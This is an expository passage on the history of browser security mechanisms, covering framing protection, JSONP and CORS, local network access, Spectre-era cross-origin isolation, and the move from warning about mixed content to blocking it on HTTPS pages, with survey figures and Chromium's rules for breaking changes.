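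The IETF published a description of the header, Ross and Gondrom's *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options* (2013), more than four years after Microsoft's announcement. It recorded what browsers already did, including where they disagreed. Only some browsers supported ALLOW-FROM, a third value that named a single permitted site. SAMEORIGIN left a gap because the browsers examined compared the framed page only with the outermost one. If a shop showed an outside advert in a frame, the advert could frame the shop's checkout page, and the check would pass because the outermost page was still the shop's.

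Chrome took two attempts to close the hole. The first, in 2013, broke sites, and Google reverted it. For the second, Google engineer Mike West proposed checking every enclosing page in *Intent to Ship* (2017), and reported that usage of the old behaviour was close to zero. A colleague then noticed that Chrome no longer contained the usage counter. The corrected figure was still only 0.00426% of framed navigations, yet shops soon reported that payment forms from Authorize.net and Chase Paymentech had stopped working. In the Authorize.net case, the shop framed the payment company's form, which framed a small page from the shop to report the result. Chrome blocked that inner page because the payment company's form sat between two pages from the same shop.

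The shops fixed this with frame-ancestors, a newer rule in Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that Mozilla first developed to control what a page may load. The rule lists the sites that may frame a page, so a shop can allow its payment company and refuse everyone else. If a page also sends X-Frame-Options, modern browsers follow frame-ancestors.

The sandbox attribute protects the outer page from the page it frames. The outer page's author adds it to an iframe to restrict what the framed page can do, such as running scripts or opening new windows. It helps a news site that carries untrusted adverts, but it doesn't protect a shop framed by a hostile page. According to the *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, part of the HTTP Archive's yearly survey of the web, 22.7% of iframes had the attribute, up from 20.0% a year earlier. On mobile pages, 98.5% of the iframes with the attribute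 still allowed scripts.

### How many sites remain open

Two surveys from June 2026 tested the million most popular domains. Kopriva's *How has use of framing protection security headers changed* (2026) found at least one of the two framing headers on 29.7% of them, up from 14.4% in 2023, which leaves about 70% open to framing. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (2026) found X-Frame-Options on 327,918 of the 819,002 sites that responded, or 40%. It also found frame-ancestors in 77,873 policies, though many of those sites probably send both headers. Helme's figures therefore leave between 50% and 60% of responding sites open to framing, depending on the overlap. The Web Almanac found X-Frame-Options on about 35% of sites in 2025.

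These figures overstate the danger in some ways. Helme's crawler requests only a site's home page, and some owners protect only their login and payment pages. Clickjacking poses little risk to a page with no login and nothing to click. Since Chrome changed how it handles cookies in 2020, a framed page from another site also usually loads logged out. That change probably did more to prevent clickjacking on neglected sites than either header.

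It does not stop overlay phishing, which Kopriva describes as the most common abuse today. The attacker fills the screen with a frame of the victim's own company website and lays a fake login box over it. The victim sees a familiar site and types a password. The attack involves no cookie. Roc described both techniques, covering a frame and faking a login screen, in 2002, when he argued that transparent frames added nothing new. A framing header would make the attack less convincing, because the fake box would appear over an error message.

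Some site owners try to protect themselves by setting X-Frame-Options inside the page's HTML, where browsers ignore it. The Web Almanac found 5,564 such pages, almost 600 more than the year before.

### Why the default never changed

In November 2020, West (2020) asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group to review a proposal to change the default so that browsers would treat a page that sent neither header as if it had sent SAMEORIGIN. Sites that wanted others to frame them would have to declare it. West cited clickjacking and newer attacks that exploit processor flaws to read data across sites. His slides from that December gave this reason for the change: "Less-informed developers remain vulnerable."

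Browsers have not adopted it. Any site can still embed a page that sends neither header, and W3C's *Post-Spectre Web Development* still tells developers to opt in to protection. The reason is lock-in. Braun points out in *Modern solutions against cross-site attacks* that browser makers cannot remove a feature while many sites use it.

Many sites use iframes. The Web Almanac counted 33.3 million on the mobile pages it crawled. Nearly 30% of them grant the framed page some special permission, by far the most common being to play protected media, which suggests that many are video players. Frames also hold maps, payment forms, social media buttons and adverts. The companies behind most of these could keep them working by adding a header to their responses. The problem is small sites that appear in other people's pages and have nobody to update them. West agreed that reaching them was important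 and hoped that blog posts and developer tools would do it. He doubted that browser warnings would help, because they would seem to blame the outer page for something the framed page had left out.

### What a refusal signal would have cost in 1996

Supporters of shipping first can point to all these uses. By pasting in a line of HTML, a small shop can take card payments and a club can show a map to its hall, without negotiating with the company that supplies the page. If browsers had required the framed site's permission from the start, an unknown number of experiments might never have begun. Many early authors also kept their pages on a university's or internet provider's server and could not have added a header to grant it.

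None of this counts against a signal that let a site refuse to be framed. Frames would have worked as before for every other site, so no existing page would have broken. Navigator already read instructions from servers, such as the header that sets a cookie, and browser makers later copied X-Frame-Options quickly, which suggests that the programming was easy. Nobody had described clickjacking in 1996, so Netscape could not have added the signal to prevent it. But a designer could have asked whether site owners might object to their pages appearing inside someone else's, and publishers did object, for reasons unrelated to security.

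An earlier refusal signal would have had limited benefit, however. Seventeen years after Internet Explorer 8 introduced one, most sites still do not use it, and there is little reason to think owners in 1996 would have been more attentive. It would mainly have helped banks, large shops and others with security staff, who relied until 2009 on scripts that did not work. Protecting everyone else would have required browsers to block framing by default, a change that became more disruptive every year. By 2002, as roc's objection about adverts shows, many sites already depended on frames. A refusal signal remained easy to add, so Mozilla could have added one in 2002 at little risk, even if it thought Ruderman was probably wrong.

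## Requests between sites, 1999 to 2026

A hostile page can forge requests to other sites and frame their pages, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the responses. The policy also hindered sites that wanted to share data. In 1999 Microsoft added the interface that became XMLHttpRequest to Internet Explorer 5, which let a script fetch data without reloading the page. Other browsers copied it, and within a few years developers wanted to combine data from several sites, such as one company's maps and another's house prices. A script could already make the browser send a request to the map company, but it had no approved way to read the response, even if the company was willing to share it.

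### Data loaded as a script

Since a page may run scripts from any site, a server could share data by wrapping it in a script. Bob Ippolito described this method in December 2005 and called it JSONP, after JSON, a common text format for data. Suppose a page at planner.example wants to show appointments that the user keeps at calendar.example:

1. The planner page defines a function called showItems.
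2. It adds a script element with the address calendar.example/items?callback=showItems.
3. The calendar server replies with a line of program code, such as `showItems({"9:00": "Dentist"})`.
4. The browser runs that line as it would run any script, and the data reaches the planner's function.

Loading the data as a script worked in every browser and needed no new standard, but *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) points out that it exposed both sites. The planner had to trust the calendar completely, because the reply ran as code before the planner could check it. The browser also attached the user's calendar login cookie to the script request, so any page on the web could load the user's appointments the same way unless the calendar's developers added their own check. In January 2006 Jeremiah Grossman showed that a hostile page could collect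 a Gmail user's contacts by loading them as a script.

### How Cross-Origin Resource Sharing works

Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) gives the site that holds the data a direct way to let another origin read it. With CORS, the planner can fetch the appointments as plain data:

1. A script on https://planner.example asks the browser to fetch https://calendar.example/items.
2. The browser sends the request and adds `Origin: https://planner.example`. The script cannot change this header, which identifies the site without revealing the full address of the page.
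3. If the calendar's owner wants to share, the server adds `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://planner.example` to its reply.
4. The browser compares the two values. If they match, it passes the reply to the script, and otherwise it withholds it.

A server whose owner has never heard of CORS does not send the permission header, so its data stays as private as before. A server that publishes data for everyone can put an asterisk in the header instead of an origin.

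If the planner wants to delete an appointment, the browser has to get permission before it sends the request. It does so with an extra request called a preflight:

1. The browser sends a request with the method OPTIONS, which includes the planner's origin and the line `Access-Control-Request-Method: DELETE`. It contains no cookies.
2. The calendar server replies with `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://planner.example` and `Access-Control-Allow-Methods: PUT, DELETE`. It can add `Access-Control-Max-Age: 3628800`, which allows the browser to reuse the permission for up to 42 days.
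3. The browser sends the real DELETE request. The reply must include the planner's origin again, or the script cannot read it.

The browser leaves cookies out of a script's request to another site unless the script sets an option to include them. If it does, the browser lets the script read the reply only if the server sends `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true` and names the script's origin in full instead of using an asterisk. Without this rule, a developer who used an asterisk for convenience could expose every logged-in user's data to any site on the web.

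### No new power over old servers

The designers decided which requests needed a preflight by asking what a hostile page could already make a browser send. W3C's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing* (2013) defines the requests that skip the preflight, which it calls simple requests, as "congruent" with those that existing browsers could already produce. Before any other request from a script, the browser sends a preflight to check that the server is prepared for it. Under this rule, a new browser feature must not let an attacker send an old server anything the attacker could not already make a browser send.

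| Request from a script to another site | Could an older page already cause it? | Preflight |
|---|---|---|
| GET | Yes, with an image or a link | No |
| POST, labelled as form data or plain text | Yes, with a form | No |
| POST, labelled as JSON | No | Yes |
| Any request with a header that the site's developers invented | No | Yes |
| PUT or DELETE | No | Yes |

The odd-looking treatment of POST follows from how HTML forms work. A form can send only three content types, and a script may send the same three without a preflight.

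Attackers could already do a lot with forms. Chen and colleagues describe an older attack in which a hostile page submits a form to a mail server inside the victim's company, with mail commands hidden in the form's contents. The server ignores the lines it does not recognise and carries out the rest. Browser makers responded by blocking connections to certain ports, but in 2018 Chrome blocked 63 ports while Edge and Internet Explorer blocked only eight. W3C could satisfy its rule without solving this problem, as long as CORS did not make it worse.

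The preflight was a precaution against attacks that nobody could have observed, such as a script on one site deleting records on another, because browsers did not allow them. Request forgery was a close precedent, though, and W3C's *Access Control for Cross-Site Requests* (2008), an earlier draft of CORS, gives protecting servers from requests with side effects as the reason for the preflight. Adding the preflight at that point broke nothing, because it required one extra exchange only for kinds of request that no page had yet sent. It also protected unmaintained servers, because an old server would not answer the OPTIONS request with the right headers, and the browser would then not send the actual request.

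The rule did nothing to prevent request forgery, because simple requests still take effect on the server, so W3C told developers to keep using secret tokens. Chen and colleagues think this was a missed opportunity. They accept that browsers could not start sending preflights for ordinary forms, but think the new script interfaces did not need the same exemption, since no existing site used them.

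### Drafts, rivals and the Fetch standard

W3C published its first note on the subject in June 2005 and a series of drafts from 2006, at first under the name "access control". Microsoft preferred a narrower design, XDomainRequest, which it released with Internet Explorer 8 in March 2009. It allowed only GET and POST and did not let scripts add headers, so it needed no preflight. Because it never sent cookies, a server that trusted the wrong origin could not leak a logged-in user's data, but XDomainRequest was also of little use to developers who wanted that data. Microsoft added CORS to Internet Explorer 10 in 2012.

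Another proposal, W3C's *Uniform Messaging Policy* (2010), would have made requests independent of origin as well as cookies, so a server would have to base its decision on something in the request itself, such as a secret token. This was close to the capabilities that Hardy favoured. The proposal never became a standard, but the 2013 CORS text similarly advises developers to pass tokens for specific permissions instead of relying on cookies when several sites work together. It warns that a hostile participant could otherwise use the browser as a confused deputy.

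By then it was too late to change the basic design. Browser makers began shipping CORS in January 2009, while W3C was still debating it, and their versions accepted only one origin in the permission header. The 2010 draft allowed a list of origins, but no browser maker implemented this, partly because sites would then have had to handle differences between browsers. W3C made CORS a formal Recommendation on 16 January 2014 (Barstow 2014), five years after browsers had settled how it worked. WHATWG had meanwhile put the rules into its Fetch standard, which covers browser requests in general. Browser makers followed that standard, and in August 2017 W3C's members began the process of declaring the W3C version obsolete.

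### Where CORS broke its own rule

CORS gave attackers new powers over old servers because its designers compared the types of request and overlooked some of the details. Before CORS, the browser wrote nearly all of a cross-site request. The new interfaces let a script choose the values of several headers and every byte of the body.

Chen and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with this freedom. Browsers were supposed to accept only three values for the Content-Type header without a preflight, but all five they tested checked only the beginning of the value. They added attack code after a valid beginning and sent it from a web page to a server on their own internal network. The server ran Apache Struts, a web framework with a known flaw in how it read that header, and the attack gave them control of it. In another test, they created files on a Mac file server inside their network.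 An ordinary form could not have done this, because browsers cut off or altered some of the bytes that the file-sharing protocol needs.

They also found a way to tell whether a visitor had a cookie for some other site. Web servers reject requests whose headers are too long, typically above 8 to 64 kilobytes, but browsers let scripts send at least 16 megabytes of headers. An attacker could pad the headers until they were just under the server's limit. If the browser then added a cookie, the request went over the limit and the server returned an error, which the attacker could detect from the timing. A page could use this to guess that someone had visited the website of a hospital or a political candidate.

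WHATWG accepted that these were faults in the standard as well as in browsers. It banned some characters from the headers that scripts may set freely, limited the headers' size, and blocked the ports that Apple's file sharing uses. Chen and colleagues preferred a preflight before any request whose headers or contents a script can change. WHATWG refused because the interfaces had launched nine years earlier and the change might break existing websites.

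Any later browser feature can break the rule again. Many developers relied on the preflight for JSON to defend against request forgery. Chrome then added sendBeacon, a function for small background messages that could send JSON to another site without a preflight, and their sites lost that protection.

### Misconfigured permissions

CORS also depends on site owners to grant permission correctly. Chen and colleagues used a commercial database to find 97,199,966 subdomains of the 50,000 most popular websites. They sent each subdomain requests with several suspicious origins and recorded which origins it allowed. Of the 481,589 subdomains that used CORS, 132,476 (27.5%) had at least one insecure setting.

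Many of these settings are dangerous only in combination with another weakness. About 17.5% of the subdomains trusted every other subdomain of the same site, which matters if an attacker can take over one of them. An overlapping 12.7% trusted the unencrypted version of their own site, which matters if an attacker controls the network. FedEx had this fault, and the researchers showed that such an attacker could read customers' home addresses and credit card details. More seriously, 10.4% trusted origins that an attacker could set up. Even some of those subdomains may hold only public data, since the survey tested permissions, not what they protected.

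The most common mistakes result from the decision to allow only one origin in the header. A company that wants to share data with five partners has to write code that checks each request's origin and returns it if it is on the list. Some developers checked only how the name ended, so a rule for example.com also accepted attackexample.com. Others returned whatever origin the browser had sent, which meant trusting every site.

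The special rule for cookies did not prevent this. Some developers combined an asterisk with permission for credentials, which browsers reject. Of 11 popular software packages that add CORS to a website, eight handled that combination by copying the requester's origin into the reply. Browsers accepted the reply, so any site could read the logged-in user's data. The teams behind three of the packages changed this behavior after Chen and colleagues reported it.

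Barratt (2018), a developer commenting on the Fetch standard, concluded that browsers had chosen the greater danger, because he thought administrators were more likely to misconfigure CORS than to leave an internal site completely open. The survey supports his view that such errors are common, but it does not show that dropping the check would have been safer. A CORS mistake exposes a site whose owner tried to share something, but without the check, hostile pages could read every unprotected internal site, even if its owner had done nothing. Sites that needed to share would also have kept using JSONP, which can expose users' data to everyone by default.

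### Devices behind the router

Simple requests can also reach printers, routers and other devices that only people on the same network are supposed to use. The router attacks in Mexico, reported in January 2008, relied on this. The internet's addressing rules had set aside certain addresses for private networks long before that, but as WICG's *Local Network Access* notes, browser makers made little use of the distinction for over two decades. (WICG is a W3C community group where browser makers draft early proposals.)

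Google's first remedy, Private Network Access, extended the CORS preflight. Before a public page could contact a private device, the browser would send the device a request for permission, and the device would have to reply with `Access-Control-Allow-Private-Network: true`. The original preflight covered requests that browsers had never sent before, but public pages had been contacting private devices for years, some for good reasons. Most of those devices would never receive an update that let them send the new header.

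Chrome began in 2021 with a partial measure, which stopped unencrypted public pages from contacting private devices but let sites apply for a temporary exemption. *Private Network Access update* (Rigoudy and Luo, 2021) was revised repeatedly as the end of the exemption moved to Chrome 109, then 114, then 117. Chromium reported that about 0.1% of page visits used the feature, and its developers called the compatibility risk "small but non-negligible". The preflights went worse, and Chromium developers turned off one version because failed preflights seemed to be breaking requests. From Chrome 104, the browser only warned developers about failures. Google planned to enforce the preflights in Chrome 130, but Chrome's *Private Network Access on hold* (2024) announced that compatibility problems had stopped the rollout.

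The replacement, Local Network Access, asks the user, rather than the device, for permission. When a site tries to contact the user's printer, the browser shows a prompt, so the user can allow a printer maker's support page and refuse an unfamiliar forum. Chao (2025), a Google engineer, wrote that the switch was made because sites are much easier to update than devices. He acknowledged that the device no longer takes part in the decision and that someone has to explain another prompt to users.

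Chao also cited a recent case of harm. In June 2025, researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex apps on Android phones were listening for connections from the phone's browser. The companies' scripts on ordinary websites passed identifiers to the apps, which linked people's browsing to their accounts. Other sites have defensible reasons to contact the user's device. In *Web Weirdness*, ericlaw (2023) found that the login page of Fidelity, an investment company, tried to connect to a series of ports on the visitor's computer. Remote-control software uses several of those ports, so the page was probably checking for fraudsters operating the customer's machine.

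Chrome 142 introduced the prompt in October 2025, nearly eighteen years after the reports from Mexico. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* reports that Chrome 145 split the permission in two, one for devices on the network and one for software on the user's own machine. It also reports that Google moved the prompt for WebSockets, a type of long-lasting connection, from Chrome 144 to 147 because of the holidays and concerns from businesses. Chrome 147 came out in April 2026. Sites that still cannot meet the encryption requirement may opt out of it until Chrome 152.

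Firefox has since adopted the protection. LWN's *Firefox 150 released* (2026) reported in April that Mozilla had announced it for all users and then removed the line from its release notes. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual desktop rollout from version 151 to 153, with Android to come later. CyberInsider reports that version 153, released in July, had the protection on by default for desktop users. Apple has not committed to adding it. *Implement Local Network Access* (Reno, 2023), the entry for the feature in the bug tracker of WebKit, Safari's engine, is still marked as new.

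Chrome does not show the prompt when one device on a local network contacts another, or when the whole page moves to a local address, though such a move can still carry a forged request. Van Ieperen, in *Local Network Access Standard*, finds that the prompt works well against an outside website that pretends to be a local one, but less well if the website's owner also controls an app on the user's phone, as Meta and Yandex did. The site and the app need to exchange only a short identifier. Van Ieperen shows that the site can hide one in the server name that the browser sends when it starts an encrypted connection, even if the connection then fails. WICG's draft makes the browser check for permission only after it has opened the connection, though its editors plan to move the check earlier.

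### Spectre and cross-origin isolation

The designers of CORS and the preflight had at least a precedent for the attacks they feared. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on processors that no threat model for the web had included. It works in three steps:

1. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the data it touched stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory.
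2. The attacker's code leads the processor into a wrong guess that reads memory the code has no right to read, and uses the secret value to choose which harmless item to load into the cache.
3. The code then times how long each harmless item takes to read. The fastest one reveals the secret.

Browsers often kept several sites' data in the same process, a running program with its own area of memory. The browser's code enforced the same-origin policy through checks that a script could bypass if it could read the process's memory directly. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) concluded that the main remedy was to move other sites' data out of the attacker's process.

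The attack needs a very precise clock, and a page could build one with SharedArrayBuffer, a feature browsers introduced in 2017 that lets a page's threads share memory. One thread constantly adds to a number, and another times an event by reading the number before and after it. Browser makers switched the feature off within days of the disclosure, which they could do because it was only months old and few pages depended on it.

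They could not stop pages from loading content from other sites, which Spectre had also made dangerous. A hostile page could request a bank's private data as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the data would already be in the page's process. Google (2018) responded by giving each site its own process in Chrome and by blocking pages from loading other sites' HTML, XML or JSON in this way. Chrome (2021) later admitted that this stopped only data in the wrong format. A hostile page could still load a private image, such as a scanned document, if the attacker could guess its address.

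Browser makers settled on restoring shared memory to a page if its server sends two headers that isolate it from other sites. Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy separates the page from windows that belong to other sites. Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy stops the page from loading anything from another site unless that site has agreed, either through CORS or a header of its own. With these restrictions, the page's process should contain no other site's data without that site's consent, so a precise clock does much less harm.

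Firefox restored shared memory on these terms in July 2020. Chrome did the same on Android in January 2021 and extended the requirement to desktop computers later that year, with a temporary exemption for sites that were not ready. The change did not break pages that do not need shared memory, which can still load other sites' content as before. Developers who want the feature have to isolate their pages, and if a page carries adverts or a payment form from another company, that company has to cooperate before the page can be isolated.

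## Insecure content on secure pages, 1995 to 2026

Cookies, frames and cross-site requests let one site interfere with another, but insecure content on a secure page helps an attacker who controls part of the network between the browser and the server, such as the owner of a café's wifi router. HTTPS, which Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s, is meant to stop that attacker. It encrypts HTTP traffic and requires the server to present a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the server's key belongs to the site the user asked for.

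But the encryption covers each request separately. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017) estimates that a typical page needs around 100 requests, and any of them will travel over plain HTTP if the page's author wrote an address that begins with http://. Browser makers call these insecure parts mixed content.

### How one insecure file undoes a secure page

Suppose a bank's page at https://bank.example counts its visitors with a script from http://stats.example, and a customer opens the page on a hostile network.

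1. The browser fetches the bank's page over HTTPS. The attacker can neither read nor change it.
2. The browser requests the script over HTTP, in readable text.
3. The attacker intercepts the request and replies with a different script.
4. The browser runs the attacker's script with the full authority of the bank's page, so it can read the customer's password and send it away.

Mozilla's *Mixed Content Blocking Enabled in Firefox 23!* (2013) divides mixed content into two kinds. Active content, such as scripts, style sheets and frames, can change the rest of the page or steal data from it. Passive content, meaning images, audio and video, affects only its own part of the page, but an attacker can still do harm with it. W3C's *Mixed Content* (2023) gives the examples of a fabricated stock chart and a mail program whose "Delete" and "Reply" icons the attacker has swapped. An insecure image from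 the page's own host can also expose the user's login cookie, unless the cookie has the Secure attribute.

Browser makers separated active from passive content partly by how dangerous it was and partly by how many pages blocking it would break. Mozilla classed fonts as active even though a font cannot alter the rest of a page, because it believed few secure pages used insecure fonts and a browser can always substitute a default. Browser makers disagreed more about frames. An insecure frame cannot alter the page around it, but an attacker can fill it with a fake login form or use it to redirect the whole page. In 2013 Firefox and Internet Explorer treated frames as active, while Chrome treated them as passive. By 2019 Chrome blocked insecure frames too.

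### From warnings to blocking

This threat was hardly speculative. HTTPS is designed to protect against attackers on the network, and they can change a script sent over HTTP. Even so, for years browsers only warned users. Internet Explorer asked whether to display the "nonsecure items" on a page, and other browsers altered or removed the padlock. Blocking the insecure content would have broken working pages, and users would have blamed the browser.

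The warnings had little effect. W3C concluded that a padlock icon marking a page as only partly secure did not show users whether to trust the page and gave developers too little reason to fix the page.

Microsoft and Google began blocking insecure scripts by default in 2011. Mozilla followed with Firefox 23 in August 2013, after testing the blocker as an optional setting since Firefox 18. Users could load a blocked script by clicking a shield in the address bar. Mozilla knew at the time that the blocker had gaps, such as missing scripts whose secure address redirected to an insecure one. Mozilla decided to protect users from the cases it could catch and fix the others later.

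Mozilla did not block insecure images, audio and video because too many pages used them, including YouTube's. Blocking them would have triggered so many alerts that users would have stopped paying attention. Mozilla also worried about people on slow connections, since sites would have had to encrypt several megabytes of pictures and video instead of a few kilobytes of script.

W3C published its first draft on the subject, *Mixed Content* (2014), in July 2014, when all three companies were already blocking scripts. By then the rule was penalising sites that tried to become safer, because an old page with http addresses in it worked over HTTP but broke when its owner moved it to HTTPS. W3C's *Upgrade Insecure Requests* (2015) acknowledged the "real headache" for administrators with a lot of old content. It let them add a line to the Content Security Policy header that tells the browser to treat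 every http address in the page as https.

### How HTTPS became normal

Browser makers could not go further while most of the web was unencrypted. That changed within about five years.

| When | What was measured | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pages opened in Chrome | 30–45% |
| 2019 | Time spent browsing in Chrome, on each major platform | Over 90% |
| About 2020 | Pages opened in Chrome | 95–99% |
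| 2024 | Requests made by Firefox | 93% |
| 2025 | Pages on public sites opened in Chrome | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |

The Chrome page figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), which notes that growth has largely stopped since 2020. The Firefox figure counts requests instead of pages, so it does not indicate a decline.

Certificates were one obstacle, because site owners usually had to buy them, install them by hand and remember to renew them. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, has issued free certificates to the public since December 2015. A program on the site's server requests a certificate and shows that it controls the site by placing a file specified by Let's Encrypt at a particular address there. Once Let's Encrypt finds the file, it issues the certificate,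 which lasts 90 days and is renewed automatically by the program. Web hosting companies could therefore switch on HTTPS for all their customers at once.

Google pressed sites to adopt HTTPS. In August 2014 it began to favour HTTPS pages slightly in search results, which gave marketing departments a reason to care. In January 2017 Chrome started to label HTTP pages "Not Secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages. Let's Encrypt was growing over the same period, and many large sites chose to encrypt for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the spread of HTTPS. Free certificates probably mattered most to small sites, because some of their owners could not otherwise have afforded to respond to the label or the ranking change.

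### Repairing pages instead of breaking them

Once most servers supported HTTPS, many http addresses in old pages pointed to files that were also available securely. Chrome's developers could then replace the choice between warning and blocking with an automatic repair:

1. A secure page asks for an image at http://photos.example/cat.jpg.
2. The browser changes the address to https://photos.example/cat.jpg before sending anything.
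3. If the server replies securely, the image appears as usual. If not, the browser leaves it out and does not try HTTP.

The upgrade to secure addresses applies only to images, audio and video. Browsers already blocked insecure scripts, and W3C saw a risk in loading them from a secure address, which might hold an outdated library with known flaws. An upgraded image request could also return something the page's author did not intend, such as a redirect to a tracking company, but W3C expected this to be very rare.

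Google tested the idea before committing to it. Chromium's *Intent to Implement* (2018) planned a trial on 1% of ordinary Chrome users, comparing versions that fell back to HTTP with versions that did not. Emily Stark, a Chrome engineer, reported in *mixed content level 2 spec* (2019) that by September 2019 the trial covered half of Chrome's beta users and about 1% of page loads had a broken part. Google therefore decided to begin with audio and video, which are much rarer than images.

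Google's *No More Mixed Messages About HTTPS* (2019) announced that Chrome 79 would add a setting to allow insecure content on a chosen site, Chrome 80 would upgrade audio and video to HTTPS, and Chrome 81 would upgrade images. The first two stages went roughly to plan. In April 2020, the same month it paused its change to cookies, Google postponed the image upgrade until at least Chrome 84. According to a comment on Mozilla's *Enable security.mixed_content.upgrade_display_content*, the upgrade did arrive in Chrome 84, which came out in July 2020.

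Chrome next began blocking insecure downloads from secure pages, one group of file types at a time. Google's *M86 Chrome Enterprise Release Notes* (2020) describes a schedule that started with programs in Chrome 85, then added archives, documents such as PDFs and finally everything else, with warnings one version before each block. Whalley (2021), in *2020 Q4 Summary from Chrome Security*, confirmed that the last stage had arrived with Chrome 88.

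Firefox began upgrading images, audio and video to HTTPS by default only in version 127, in June 2024. Mozilla's engineers had tested the feature years earlier, and one wrote that the hard part was knowing when they could switch it on "without causing a user revolt".

### How Chromium decides what it may break

Chromium has a written policy for changes that break existing pages. The developer announces the plan on a public mailing list, and three of the people responsible for Blink, Chromium's page engine, must approve it. This group considered more than 200 such proposals between April 2013 and March 2017 and approved some version of about 85%.

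Their main evidence comes from Chrome's use counters, which record how often pages rely on a feature. A counter stores one bit per tab, so a page counts as using the feature if any frame inside it does (West, 2020). The counters miss users in China, where the government's filters block Google's measurement servers, and users on many company networks that switch reporting off.

Chromium's thresholds for removing features have tightened with experience. In *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*, Jägenstedt (2014) wrote in March that Chromium's developers warned of a removal only when use had fallen below about 0.03% of page views. The next month, after complaints from web developers forced the team to restore some features, Vafai (2014) argued in *rethinking our removal policy* that 0.03% was too high by at least a factor of ten, particularly for old features that every browser supported. Under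 the present policy, a change is trivial only below about 0.00001%, while 0.001% is considered small but not trivial.

A feature can matter even when almost no pages use it. Chromium removed one kind of frame address that appeared in 0.0000008% of page views, about 6,000 a month out of Chrome's 771 billion, then had to restore it for some customers because public kiosks depended on it. Security can justify much more disruption. Phishers were using "data:" addresses, which contain a whole page within them, to imitate other sites. Chromium therefore stopped pages from sending a tab to such an address, even though 0.05% of all navigations did so.

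Chrome's developers can soften a change in several ways. An origin trial lets a site try a new feature early by registering its origin with Google. A deprecation trial works the same way, but lets the site temporarily keep using a feature that Chrome is removing. An enterprise policy lets a company's administrator restore the old behaviour on all the company's machines. Google can also switch many changes off remotely if they go wrong.

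The decision on audio and video shows what the percentages mean in practice. Stark's figures for September 2019 allow a rough calculation:

- Insecure audio appeared on 0.029% of page loads, and about 7.5% of it worked over HTTPS. The change would therefore break audio on about 0.029 × 0.925 = 0.027% of page loads.
- Insecure video appeared on 0.080% of page loads, and about 75% of it worked. The change would break video on about 0.080 × 0.25 = 0.020%.
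- Together that makes 0.047%, which Stark rounded to 0.05%. At 771 billion page views a month, it is about 360 million views a month, or 12 million a day.

Use counters record page views, not people. The change would have affected 360 million people if each met one broken page a month, or 12 million if each met one every day, perhaps on a favourite podcast site. Either way, the share of page views affected was almost fifty times the level that Chromium calls small but not trivial.

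The Blink reviewers approved it anyway. West, who gave the first approval, thought that protecting users clearly outweighed the breakage and that Google could reverse the change quickly if the trials had missed something. He also asked for instructions so that companies could exempt their internal video servers. Another reviewer, Yoav Weiss, found the numbers "a bit high" but wanted a default that would push media companies to upgrade. Stark had found that site owners responded best to warnings with a firm date. A month later Mark Scott, who had worked on moving video to HTTPS, recalled that about four years earlier the companies that deliver video for websites had charged around 30% more for HTTPS. That surcharge seemed to have mostly disappeared in North America, but he was unsure about other regions.

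### Asking before opening an insecure page

The mixed content rules protect pages that are already secure, but not users who follow a link to an http address. An attacker needs only one such visit to send the browser somewhere harmful. Thompson and colleagues write that attackers have used insecure visits to compromise devices in a targeted attack.

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chrome's "Not Secure" label appears only after the browser has connected, which is too late to prevent an attack on that connection. The label never appears if an http address immediately redirects to a secure page.

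In 2022 Google added an optional Chrome setting that tries HTTPS first and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. In April 2026 Google turned it on for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stricter protection against dangerous sites. Google announced on 21 October 2026 that the setting was on by default for everyone, matching the date it had given a year earlier.

Google limited the number of warnings so that users would not learn to ignore them. Chrome does not warn again about an insecure site that the user visits regularly. It also exempts private addresses, such as a router's settings page at 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so no single owner could get a certificate for it. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to abuse it. In a trial, half of users saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three.

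Some of the remaining HTTP sites stayed on HTTP because of mixed content blocking. A manufacturer's setup page might need to contact a printer in the user's home, which could answer only over HTTP. The browser would block this request from a secure page, so manufacturers kept their setup pages insecure. Chrome now allows the request if the user grants the site access to the local network.

### Whether this case shows that retrofitting works

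Supporters of shipping first can fairly cite this history. The default changed for nearly everyone, few users noticed, and the owners of many neglected pages didn't have to do anything. In the same period, Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Its attempt to make private devices answer preflights also failed, when the feature affected about 0.1% of page visits. That was only about twice the share of pages that lost audio or video.

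But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Hardly anyone earned money from sending an image insecurely, whereas advertisers depended on third-party cookies. A secure copy of the file often already existed, so the browser could fix the problem itself, which it could not do for an old printer. Browser makers can also force some certificate changes within months, which they could not do with the world's old web pages, because certificates expire and sites have to be able to replace them. In December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave sites until 15 March 2027, a little over three months, to replace any certificate that depends on a certificate authority's ECDSA P-256 key, a widely used type. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that still use one.

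Counting from 1995, users waited about 16 years for the first browsers to block insecure scripts by default, 25 years for Chrome to upgrade images and 31 years for it to ask before opening an insecure public site. Nobody knows how many people attackers harmed in that time, because a script altered on a café's network leaves little trace on the bank's server. Much of the work and expense fell on people who had not designed the web. Donors and corporate sponsors paid for Let's Encrypt, site owners moved their pages, and Google could run two years of trials because it had the most popular browser and engineers to spare.

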